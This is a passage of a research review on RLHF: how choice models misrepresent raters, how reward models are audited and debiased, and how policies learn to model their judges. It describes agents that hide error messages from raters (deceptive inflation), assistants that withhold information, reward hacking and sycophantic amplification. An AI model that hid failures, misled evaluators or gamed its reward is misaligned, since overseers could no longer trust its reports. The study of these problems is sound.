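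Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers values from behavior has to add normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as an error, because observation alone can't supply them. A Boltzmann model with a positive rationality parameter includes a strong one, that people value most what they choose most often. Weaker assumptions may be enough. People regularly agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong, so they must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a small set of these, the rest could be inferred from data.

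### Which errors in the formula do little harm

Skalse and Abate asked how wrong a choice formula can be before the rewards inferred with it become misleading. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from a person's actions over many steps, and assumed unlimited data. If a learner assumes Boltzmann choice but uses the wrong rationality parameter, the inferred rewards still rank all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards. They proved that no other error in the Boltzmann formula guarantees a correct ranking.

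A weaker guarantee covers many more errors. The best policy under the inferred rewards is still correct if the person takes every available action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. For example, someone choosing among options with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 might pick them 50, 10 and 40 percent of the time. A Boltzmann fit would rank the worst option above the middle one but would still rank the best one first. A learner that assumes perfect choice has no such guarantee for any error, which is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann formula. But the guarantee doesn't cover the medicine case, because if raters want correct information, 60 percent of them are choosing the worse answer.

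A wrong rationality parameter changes the policy that RLHF produces, because training weighs the size of rewards against a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, β. Suppose the careful rater's true score gap between two answers is 0.5, but developers assume a rationality parameter of 1 and infer a gap of 1. If the starting policy is evenly split and β is 0.5, the trained policy favors the better answer by 7.4 to 1, instead of the 2.7 to 1 that the true gap would give. The inferred ranking is correct, but the trained policy favors the better answer too strongly.

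Modeling behavior over time also requires assuming a discount rate, which sets how much less a person values a reward that arrives one step later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an error in this rate, however small, can lead to results that are not nearly correct. In their 2022 paper, they had presumed that a nearly correct rate would give nearly correct results.

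For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 on entry, so the two cancel and the room has no effect on behavior. A learner that assumes this rate therefore can't tell whether the person's reward function includes them. At a rate of 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so entering the room gives a net reward of 10. Scaling up both the reward and the penalty can make this net reward arbitrarily large. A slightly wrong model of how actions lead to outcomes can have equally serious effects.

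Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny changes in behavior can correspond to nearly opposite rewards. For example, if one option scores 0.01 higher than another, the model predicts that a person picks it 50.25 percent of the time. If it scores 0.01 lower, the prediction is 49.75 percent. Their measure of error ignores the size of rewards, so it counts the change from one score gap to the other as a complete reversal, although a person who is almost indifferent between the options loses little from it.

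The results on discounting matter mainly for learning from demonstrations and for agents that act over many steps, because comparisons between two complete answers to one prompt involve no discount rate. Developers could also avoid some of the problems by ruling out reward functions like the one with the room, as long as they don't rule out the true one. A model can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan in which this mistake was sometimes catastrophic.

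### Raters who see only part of what happened

The formulas so far assume that people see what they are judging. Often they don't, for instance when an assistant runs commands in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, kept Boltzmann choice but replaced the reward of each option with the reward that the rater expects after seeing part of it:

$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(k\,(\mathbb{E}[G\mid o]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid o'])\big)$$

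Here *o* and *o*′ are what the rater sees of two runs, *G* is the total reward of a run, and the averages are taken over the rater's beliefs about what happened. Standard RLHF treats these votes as judgments of the runs themselves, so it trains the policy to produce runs that look good to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide any error messages from the log that the rater reads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because the user still has to discover it. Showing errors is worth 1 on average and hiding them 0.5. But a rater who sees an empty log doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software, which would be worth 0. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, they value an empty log at −2.5, so hiding errors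 appears to be worth 1.75 and training favors it. Training favors showing errors only if the rater thinks an empty log is more than 80 percent likely to mean a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy, and people overestimate it more. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a policy gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. In their example, a successful installation normally prints no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want.

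They proved that training for appearances leads to at least one of these problems whenever none of the policies that look best is actually best, provided that a given run always looks the same to the rater. In simulations of the hidden-error example with an artificial rater, the agent switched to hiding errors exactly where the theory predicted. Models have also misled human evaluators in experiments.

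If developers knew what raters believed, they could build those beliefs into the loss function. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small settings, again with an artificial rater. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the remaining setting because of an ambiguity that no learning method can remove by itself. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so developers can infer only an average of the values of those two outcomes from the rater's votes. A reward function that puts an enormous value on succeeding with errors hidden can fit those votes perfectly.

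Without such ambiguity, a small mistake about raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than the results on discount rates, but the error in the values also depends on how clearly the rater's beliefs separate different outcomes. If they barely do, even a small mistake about beliefs can matter.

A formula for human error can also give a system a reason to withhold information from a person whose goals it shares. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen if the person follows the Boltzmann model. Suppose one option is always better than the other, by either 1 or 9 points with equal probability. Someone who doesn't know the size of the gap acts on the average of 5 and picks the worse option 0.7 percent of the time. Someone who does know picks it 27 percent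 of the time when the gap is 1 and almost never when it is 9, for an average of about 13 percent. An assistant that relied on the formula would therefore keep the person uninformed. If real people don't make errors this way, withholding the information would not help them.

### Modeling what raters believe

For real tasks, nobody could write down the probability that a rater assigns to every possible run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs through features instead, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. Each run has actual features, λ, and the evaluator believes that it has features ε, which may differ. The evaluator cares about each feature to some degree, given by a list of weights *R*. To keep the theory simple, Lang and Forré assume numerical ratings rather than choices:

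$$\text{actual value}=\lambda\cdot R,\qquad \text{rating}=\varepsilon\cdot R$$

Their model can recover the right values from a mistaken rating. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator misses a security hole in a working program and rates the program 2. A system that knows what the evaluator believed infers a weight of 2 on working code. It learns nothing about security holes, and a reward function that favors them would fit equally well. The evaluator then notices a security hole in another working program and rates that program −3. The weight on security holes must therefore be −5, so the first program's actual value is also −3.

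Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the value of every run in this way. A model can be complete even if evaluators make many mistakes, but they must at least sometimes recognize each feature that matters.

Developers don't know which features people think in, so they would need a substitute for the true belief model. A substitute "covers" the true model if, for any values the person might have, some weights in the substitute reproduce both the actual value of every run and the person's rating of everything they might see. Lang and Forré proved that if a substitute covers the true model and is complete, any weights in it that match the ratings give the right values for all runs, so developers would not need to know the true model. The two requirements conflict because a richer substitute is more likely to cover the true model but may also contain more ways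 to match the ratings with the wrong values.

As a practical substitute, they propose using the internal activity of a capable AI model as the features. They cite research on sparse autoencoders, which convert such activity into features people can interpret, as evidence that linear formulas can translate it into human concepts. Developers could represent the evaluator's beliefs by prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it.

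Lang and Forré call this imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal. They note that a prompt may change a model's answers without changing its internal activity in the same way. In some earlier work, researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's answer was false.

The theorem assumes coverage, but it doesn't show that any real network covers a real person's beliefs. Matching the ratings wouldn't establish this, because a substitute might match them all and still be wrong about where the evaluator's blind spots are. The proposal would also move much of the human model out of a readable formula and into a network's activity, which is harder to audit.

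### What an audit can establish

Rawat explains that identification in economics is the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that predict the same observations. Rankings of three answers, predictions of new choices and tests for cycles can all show that a choice formula is wrong. But a formula that passes them doesn't identify a person's values, because inferring those values also requires an assumption about the person's errors.

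An auditor can test that assumption when the goal is known independently. Knox and colleagues told the people in their delivery game what each move cost or paid, so a preference for the less profitable clip could count as an error. The auditor still has to assume that participants judged the clips by the money. The measured errors would also apply to questions about medicine only if people made the same kinds of mistakes in both settings.

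For the medicine answers, an auditor could show raters a reference book and ask them again. If support for the wrong answer B fell from 60 to 20 percent, that would be good evidence that many of the original votes came from ignorance. That wouldn't show that informed choices should be the ones to count. Somebody has to decide that, and a stated choice model lets them write the decision down where others can dispute it.

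## What can an inspection of a reward model reveal?

What a reward model has learned about its raters is in its weights, where nobody has spelled it out. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual design. The network converts a prompt *x* and an answer *y* into a long list of numbers, *h*. A new last layer, in place of the one that predicted the next word, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the network to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss:

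$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y),\qquad \text{loss}=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

In a typical reward model with 8 billion weights, *h* has 4,096 numbers, so the new layer has 4,096 weights. Anyone with the file can print these weights, but their meaning depends on what the numbers in *h* stand for, which depends on the other 8 billion weights. An auditor has to experiment on the network or look inside it to find out why the wrong answer B outscores the correct answer A in the medicine example.

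### Accuracy on new comparisons

The simplest audit checks whether the reward model predicts human choices that were not in its training data. *DualEval* (2026) includes this check for prompts on which people had picked a clear winner. Depending on the subject, a public reward model predicted the winner 57 to 71 percent of the time, and a proprietary one 72 to 88 percent. Some errors are unavoidable because raters disagree. If 60 percent of them prefer one response, a model that has learned this exactly will still mispredict 40 percent of their votes. But both models were tested on the same votes, so disagreement among raters can't explain the difference between them.

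Many benchmarks instead use pairs of answers in which one is better by some standard its makers have checked. A high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a reward model can predict human preferences. *WildReward* (2026) lists two reward models that scored 90 and 94 percent on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, but only 61 and 64 percent on a set of human preferences.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of which came from real conversations with chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 percent. The best model averaged 84.1 percent overall but only 66.3 percent on precise instructions, such as to answer without using a certain letter. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of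 the rainbow. There, the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the right ones.

Tests of correctness and tests of agreement with people can favor different reward models. A reward model that had learned the raters' votes in the medicine example perfectly would score B above A, which would count as an error on RewardBench 2. Auditors therefore need tests of agreement to see whether the model describes its raters, and tests of correctness to see whether it is a good target for training.

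Benchmark scores also don't reliably predict how well training will go. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results when the reward model only picks the best of several answers. But Malik and colleagues found that in RLHF, even a high-scoring reward model can produce a much worse policy if the two come from different model families.

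Averaging over many raters also hides differences between individuals' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what particular users want, and the best model's accuracy was below 76 percent in every domain.

### Every one-word answer

A benchmark tests a reward model only on the answers included in it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten leading open reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model's vocabulary has about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

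One reward model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and another from the same developer gave its highest to "freedom". The second model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in its entire vocabulary, which an average accuracy would not have revealed. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, and that training therefore lowers the scores of the names along with those of the answers.

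The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, so the scores were not simply the reverse of those for the best thing. Common words tended to outscore rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was, this effect remained in eight of the ten models for the worst thing, but in only two for the best thing.

The data on people's preferences came from a website where 12,515 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a reward model and the volunteers was 0.29, which means they ordered a random pair the same way roughly 65 percent of the time. The reward models agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.55 between two models, or about 78 percent of pairs. "Black people" ranked around 200th of some 7,500 items among the volunteers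 and around 6,600th on average among the models. The volunteers were not a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, so the comparison can't establish how far the models depart from their own raters. Differences as extreme as the one for "Black people" are still worth investigating.

Part of the difference between reward models comes from the language models they are built on, not from raters. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons but started from two different language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the original language models,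 before any preference training.

Training on more comparisons narrowed the gap, and around 100,000 closed most of it. But reward models that started from a third language model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between some published reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved abilities of the original language model. Comparisons leave much about people's values unspecified, and the reward model evidently gets some of the rest from its starting network. A reward model is therefore partly a model of its raters and partly a model of the people who wrote the text that the network first learned from.

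One-word replies are an artificial test, since a word that sounds offensive alone may be appropriate in a sentence. The researchers found similar patterns when they searched for replies of several tokens with extreme scores, but nobody can score every possible paragraph.

### Automated searches for biases

For longer answers, auditors can have a language model guess which features raise the score and then test each guess. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) applied this method to the reward model that led RewardBench 2. The program shows a language model sample answers with their scores and asks what the high-scoring ones have in common. Other language models then rewrite answers to add or remove each proposed feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but an automated grader usually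 prefers the version without it. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

In one search, a sample answer happened to contain a typo, so the language model proposed that typos raise the score. But typos lowered it by 0.40 on average, and doubled words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the grader preferred the triple-spaced version only 3 percent of the time.

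A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding invented but plausible details raised the score by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that 93 percent of raters would choose the version with invented details, but the grader chose it about 16 percent of the time.

The program found 17 candidate biases, and 10 held up on new prompts. It found candidates for only 7 of the 20 topics the researchers tried, and it works best when some sample answers have a feature and others don't. The grader was also a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so strictly speaking these results show where two AI systems disagree. That hardly matters for triple spaces, but an auditor would want to ask people about subtler features.

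In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer in a particular pair higher than the other. They tested each explanation by editing both answers. If answer B outscored answer A because of its confident tone, making A more confident should raise A's score, and making B less confident should lower B's.

Both changes worked for 38 to 48 percent of the explanations, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The rate was 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o, which had no training for this task, and 19 to 23 percent for an older method with a fixed list of features. Some of the failures may come from clumsy rewriting instead of wrong explanations. The same explanations correctly predicted which answer had the higher score 82 to 92 percent of the time. An explanation can therefore predict the score well without naming what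 causes it, and an auditor who skipped the rewriting test would accept many explanations that fail it.

### Activity inside the network

Researchers have also tried to read a reward model from the inside. The score is a simple weighted sum of *h*, and *h* is itself a sum of contributions from the network's components. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, uses this to split the score exactly into one part for each component:

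$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{input}}+\sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell+w\cdot m_\ell\big)+b$$

Here *a* and *m* are what the two kinds of component in layer ℓ add to *h*, and *b* is a constant. In the two reward models Nadaf tested, the last component was almost always among the ten largest contributors.

The preference is not in the last layers, or at least not only there. Nadaf also ran the network on the better of two answers, replaced one component's activity with its activity on the worse answer, and measured how much the score changed. On one pair, the last component contributed 5.6 points to the score, but replacing the activity of the late components changed almost nothing, while replacing the activity of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.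 Nadaf's explanation is that other components can make up for a missing late one, whereas all later computation depends on the early ones. The test used only three pairs of answers per model, so the averages are rough, but they are enough to show that a large contribution is not evidence of a large effect.

The library can also search for directions in *h* that correspond to concepts. In one of the two models, adding more of the "agreement" direction raised the score steadily. Adding "confidence" also raised it, as did adding "hedging", its near opposite. The directions probably capture something besides the concepts they are named after, so the "agreement" result may not be a sign of sycophancy, although it looks like one.

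A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a property of an answer, such as whether it is harmful or wordy, from *h* alone. Huo and colleagues trained probes for six such properties. The probes averaged 77.9 percent accuracy on a reward model made from Llama and 75.2 percent on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama model, which had not been trained as a reward model. Most of the information the probes found therefore did not come from reward-model training. A probe can show that the network represents wordiness, but not that wordiness affects the score.

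Sparse autoencoders could help because they break *h* into many features without requiring anyone to choose the concepts in advance. Multiplying a feature's direction by *w* gives the feature's effect on the score. Two studies cited by He and colleagues found interpretable features in reward models this way. Nadaf built the tools for such an analysis but has not run it. Wang and colleagues report that their first attempts to find biases with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful than asking a language model to guess them. So far, rewriting answers and measuring how the score changes has revealed more about reward models than sparse autoencoders have.

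### Reward models built to be readable

Developers could instead design the reward model so that its reasons are visible. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, force every score to pass through ten named concepts, among them correctness, honesty and readability. One part of the model scores the answer on each concept, another part decides from the prompt how much each concept matters, and the reward is the weighted sum:

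$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

In the medicine example, suppose A scores 2 points higher than B on correctness, B scores 2 points higher than A on readability, and they score the same on everything else. If correctness has a weight of 0.5 and readability 0.7, B's total is higher by 0.4, about the same gap as before. But now an auditor can see that the model gives more weight to readability than to correctness for a question about medicine, and a developer can change the weights.

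This only works if the concept scores measure what their names describe. A neural network still produces them, and it might give B a high correctness score because B sounds confident. Training also requires answers labeled for each concept. Laguna and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of people to label them, so their model's "correctness" score is trained to match GPT-4o's labels.

It is unclear how much accuracy this design loses. Laguna and colleagues' main results compare ways of choosing which labels to collect, which all led to about the same accuracy at predicting preferences, but they don't include an ordinary reward model. Nadaf tested a reward model that combines 19 separate objectives. On a small set of clear-cut comparisons, it was right 94.2 percent of the time, against 93.5 percent for a conventional model of similar size. This suggests that splitting the score into parts need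 not reduce accuracy much on easy cases. However, raters may well respond to things that aren't on anyone's list, and a model restricted to the list would have to ignore them or count them under another name.

### Correcting a bias

Once auditors have found a bias, developers can try to remove it without retraining the model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a simple method on five reward models. To correct for length, they took correct answers to mathematics problems in a short and a long version, averaged *h* over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p* that stands for wordiness. They then removed that direction from *h* before computing the score:

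$$w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big)=\big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

The right-hand side shows that this is equivalent to editing the last layer's weights. The rest of the network still represents an answer's length, but the score no longer depends on the length direction. The table shows the findings and how much the method helped.

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
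| Length | An older model favored long answers; several newer ones marked them down even when they were correct | The difference between long and short correct answers shrank |
| Hedging | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer was hedged | The penalty shrank in all five models |
| Position | Results varied by 2 to 28 percent with the position of the correct option | The variation shrank in three models |
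| Agreement with the user | When users suggested a wrong answer, the models favored agreeing in 24 to 63 percent of cases | No improvement without side effects |
| Resemblance to a particular language model's style | Scores rose or fell with resemblance to some models' writing | Left uncorrected |

The result on hedging is directly relevant to the medicine example, in which the correct answer is the hedged one. After the correction, the reward models still scored direct answers above hedged ones when they could identify the right answer, and scored hedged answers higher when they couldn't, which is roughly what a careful rater would do.

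Applying all three corrections at once lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When Fein and colleagues used the length-corrected models to pick the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

The method did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested a reward model only on questions it got right when the user made no suggestion, so its errors were not due to ignorance. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. Agreeing is often a sign of a good answer, and the network seems to represent harmful and helpful agreement in much the same way. In the medicine example, this method might restore the points that answer A loses for hedging without removing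 the points that answer B gains for agreeing.

An alternative is to retrain the reward model on examples that target its biases. He et al. took the biases that their explainer had found and added them to answers that people had rejected, for instance by making the wording more assertive. They then trained the reward model to keep scoring these answers low. On a benchmark of tricks that inflate scores, two reward models improved from about 70 percent to 78 and 79 percent, and a third improved from 77 to 78 percent. But retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced more than half of each gain, so only the rest can be attributed to the audit.

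### Why good answers on a test are not enough

An audit of ordinary answers can miss the errors that matter most in training, because training can make rare answers common if they score highly. Suppose the starting policy gives one odd kind of answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 3 points above everything else. In a test on the starting policy's own answers, this error would affect about 1 comparison in 5,000, too few to notice. Under the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, training multiplies the odds of the odd answer by exp(3/β), which raises its share to 0.2 percent if β is 1 and to 99.7 percent if β is 0.2.

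Experiments show a similar pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model so that they could measure true quality cheaply. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels and optimized a policy against it. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then peaked and declined. Because the gold model was a neural network, the experiment can't show where the score would peak with human annotators.

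A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model with the same error on every answer still ranks them all correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the kind of answer that training makes more common.

This also means that some biases are less dangerous than they look. With β at 0.1, the 0.41 points for triple spaces would multiply the odds of using them by about 60. If the starting policy used them once in a million answers, the trained policy would still do so only about once in 17,000. The 2.52 points for invented details would multiply the odds of inventing them by nearly 90 billion, and language models already invent details fairly often. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text is too unlike anything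 it would write. An auditor can decide which biases to fix first by considering the size of each error and how often the starting policy produces the text it rewards.

Averaging over several reward models is a partial defense, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that it leaves blind spots that a policy can exploit. Retraining the reward model on new human verdicts on the policy's latest answers also slows the decline, though the benefit shrinks with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). An audit of the old reward model may no longer apply to the retrained one.

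### Advantages of a separate, frozen judge

Between those rounds, a reward model is unusually easy to study. It is a separate network with fixed weights, so an auditor can use it to score millions of answers, and a given answer will get the same score every time. It writes no text and takes no actions, so a bad score during an audit harms nobody. It is trained only to match verdicts, so there is no obvious reason for its scoring to change during a test.

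A reward model's output is also easier to interpret than a policy's. When Christian and colleagues put the one-word question to trained policies in a 2025 study, the most likely first tokens included uninformative words such as "The" and "A". Developers give up these advantages if they train the policy directly on comparisons, as in DPO.

In practice, mostly developers can use these inspection tools. The tests described here were largely on reward models that anyone can download. Nadaf points out that outsiders can't use any tool that needs access to the weights to inspect the reward models that frontier companies train their own systems with.

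## How does a policy come to model the people who judge it?

Developers train the reward model, but not the policy, to predict people's verdicts. The policy can still learn about people from the scores, and what it learns affects how it behaves with a new user or judge.

### Habits, users and judges

In the simplest case, a policy learns habits that happen to please its judges. It might learn to agree with whatever a user's wording suggests, which produces the wrong answer B in the medicine example. The network doesn't need to represent the raters or a score to do this.

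A policy could instead represent the particular person it is answering, including what they believe and how much they know. It might then give B to a patient who holds the false belief and the correct answer, A, to a pharmacist who would notice the error.

A policy could also represent the judging process (that something will score the answer by certain standards) and use this to decide what to write. Reward-seeking depends on this kind of representation. The table shows how three such policies might respond to the same hint about the medicine.

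| What the policy relies on | A patient gives the hint | A pharmacist gives the same hint | A patient gives the hint, and the prompt says that a fact-checking program will score the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of agreeing with hints | B | B | B |
| A representation of the user | B | A | B |
| A representation of the judging process | B | A if the pharmacist will be the judge | A |

These categories can overlap. Even a policy that agrees out of habit has to infer what the user is hinting at, and one model may fit different categories in different situations.

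### Why training can produce a model of people

A policy can earn high rewards without representing reward at all, because the score never enters its network. In the simplest training algorithm, the policy writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

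where η is the step size and *b* is usually the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make the answer more likely. The score determines only how far the weights move, and whether they move forward or backward.

Suppose the starting policy gives B 30 percent of the time and B outscores A by 0.41. If the policy had a single weight, the log-odds of B over A, and training used no KL penalty, the average step would raise that weight by η × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.41, or about 0.085η. After enough steps the policy would almost always give B, even though a single number cannot represent raters, users or rewards.

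A policy can earn high reward without modeling its judges. But each training step strengthens whatever computation produced the high-scoring answer, and in a large language model that computation can include knowledge of people. The model gains this knowledge in pretraining, because guesses about who wrote a text help it predict how the text continues. For example, someone who asks why doctors hide a medicine's benefits will probably continue differently from someone who asks about its dosage in children. If such guesses also help the model write answers that raters like, training on the raters' verdicts will make the guesses influence its answers more.

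### Honest answers and predicted answers

A policy may learn to model people even when its developers want only honest reports. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) imagines an AI system that learns both to make money and to answer questions, such as why Alice just wired someone 1,000 dollars. The developers train its question-answering on questions that people can answer reliably. They hope it will learn to put what it has worked out into plain language. But it could instead learn to predict what a person would say, and the two policies give the same answers on the training questions.

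A "human simulator" and a "direct translator" differ when the system has information that people lack. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a diamond on a pedestal. The diamond is still there in one case and gone in the other, but everything people can observe looks the same in both. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both cases, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

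Christiano gives two reasons why training might favor predicting people. One is that the training answers may contain predictable errors. Suppose people get 1 percent of 10,000 questions wrong, in ways that a good model of people could foresee. A policy that predicts people can then match every answer. An honest policy can't predict where the errors will fall, so at best it can put 1 percent of its probability on the mistaken answer each time. Encoding the answers with the honest policy therefore takes about 0.08 more bits per question, or roughly 800 bits in total. If learning favored the shortest description of the data, it would favor the policy that predicts people unless that policy took at least 800 more bits to describe than the honest one. Neural networks follow that principle only loosely, but the example shows why collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help. With 100,000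 questions, the honest policy would need about 8,000 extra bits to encode the answers.

The other reason is that the system may already be able to predict people. A system that makes money has to anticipate what people will do, and it can reuse that ability to anticipate their answers. To report honestly, it may first have to learn to translate its internal concepts into human language.

An experiment with mathematics problems gives the second reason some indirect support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model either with a program that checked the final answer or with a weaker language model that judged the solution, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy trained with the checker earned much less reward on new problems than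 on its training problems. This gap was much smaller for the policy trained with the judge. They conclude that convincing a judge generalizes more easily than solving the problems, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are the same for every question while mathematical skills are more specific. However, the judge was not a person, and the experiment didn't compare honest reports with predictions of human answers.

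Many machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to were more optimistic. They expected sufficiently capable models to learn to report their beliefs honestly, which would be likely if there is a simple way to translate those beliefs into language. But many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole approach.

One reader objected that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a system that has to match a person's wording needs to understand how that person thinks. Christiano replied that developers could instead train only on comparisons in which one answer is unambiguously worse, which would presumably exclude a 60–40 vote like the one on the medicine. He thought this version still had many problems. Whatever loss function developers choose, a policy could learn to do well on it instead of answering honestly.

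### From a small lean to a large one

Unlike imitation, training on comparisons can also turn a slight preference among raters into near-uniform behavior. In the medicine example, raters prefer B by 1.5 to 1, so training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the starting policy gives B 30 percent of the time, the odds rise from 0.43 to about 25, which brings B's share to 96 percent. A policy that imitated the raters' choices would give B 60 percent of the time.

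Shapira and colleagues proved when this kind of amplification happens for whole groups of answers. Let *p* be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user's false belief. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(*r*/β) over those answers and *m*₀ the average over the rest, where β is the KL coefficient. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

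In the medicine example, if A's score is set to zero, *m*₁ is 57.7 and *m*₀ is 1. The formula gives 0.21 × 56.7/18.0, or 0.66, which is the rise from 30 to 96 percent.

Agreement therefore increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. With a strong KL penalty, this is nearly the same as requiring agreeing answers to score higher on average. With a weak penalty, a few extreme scores can determine whether agreement increases. Suppose all corrections score 0, 99 percent of agreeing answers score −0.5, and the other 1 percent score 1.5. The agreeing answers score lower on average, and with β at 1 training lowers their share from 30 to 22 percent. With β at 0.1, the rare high-scoring answers raise the share above 99.9 percent.

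In the same theory, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, agreeing answers get the higher average score when the log-odds that raters prefer them are positive on average across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Corrections can therefore score higher even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative and the corrections score higher.

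These results assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, neither of which holds in practice. They also treat the policy as a list of probabilities, without describing what happens inside the network. Amplification on this scale can therefore occur whether the policy just tends to agree with the user or models the user in detail.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the lean may come partly from raters who share the user's misconception. If so, it should be strongest when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. They have not tested this conjecture. When the user is also the judge, the wording of a question reveals something about the judge, so a policy has more to gain from modeling the user.

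### Sycophantic answers and misled evaluators

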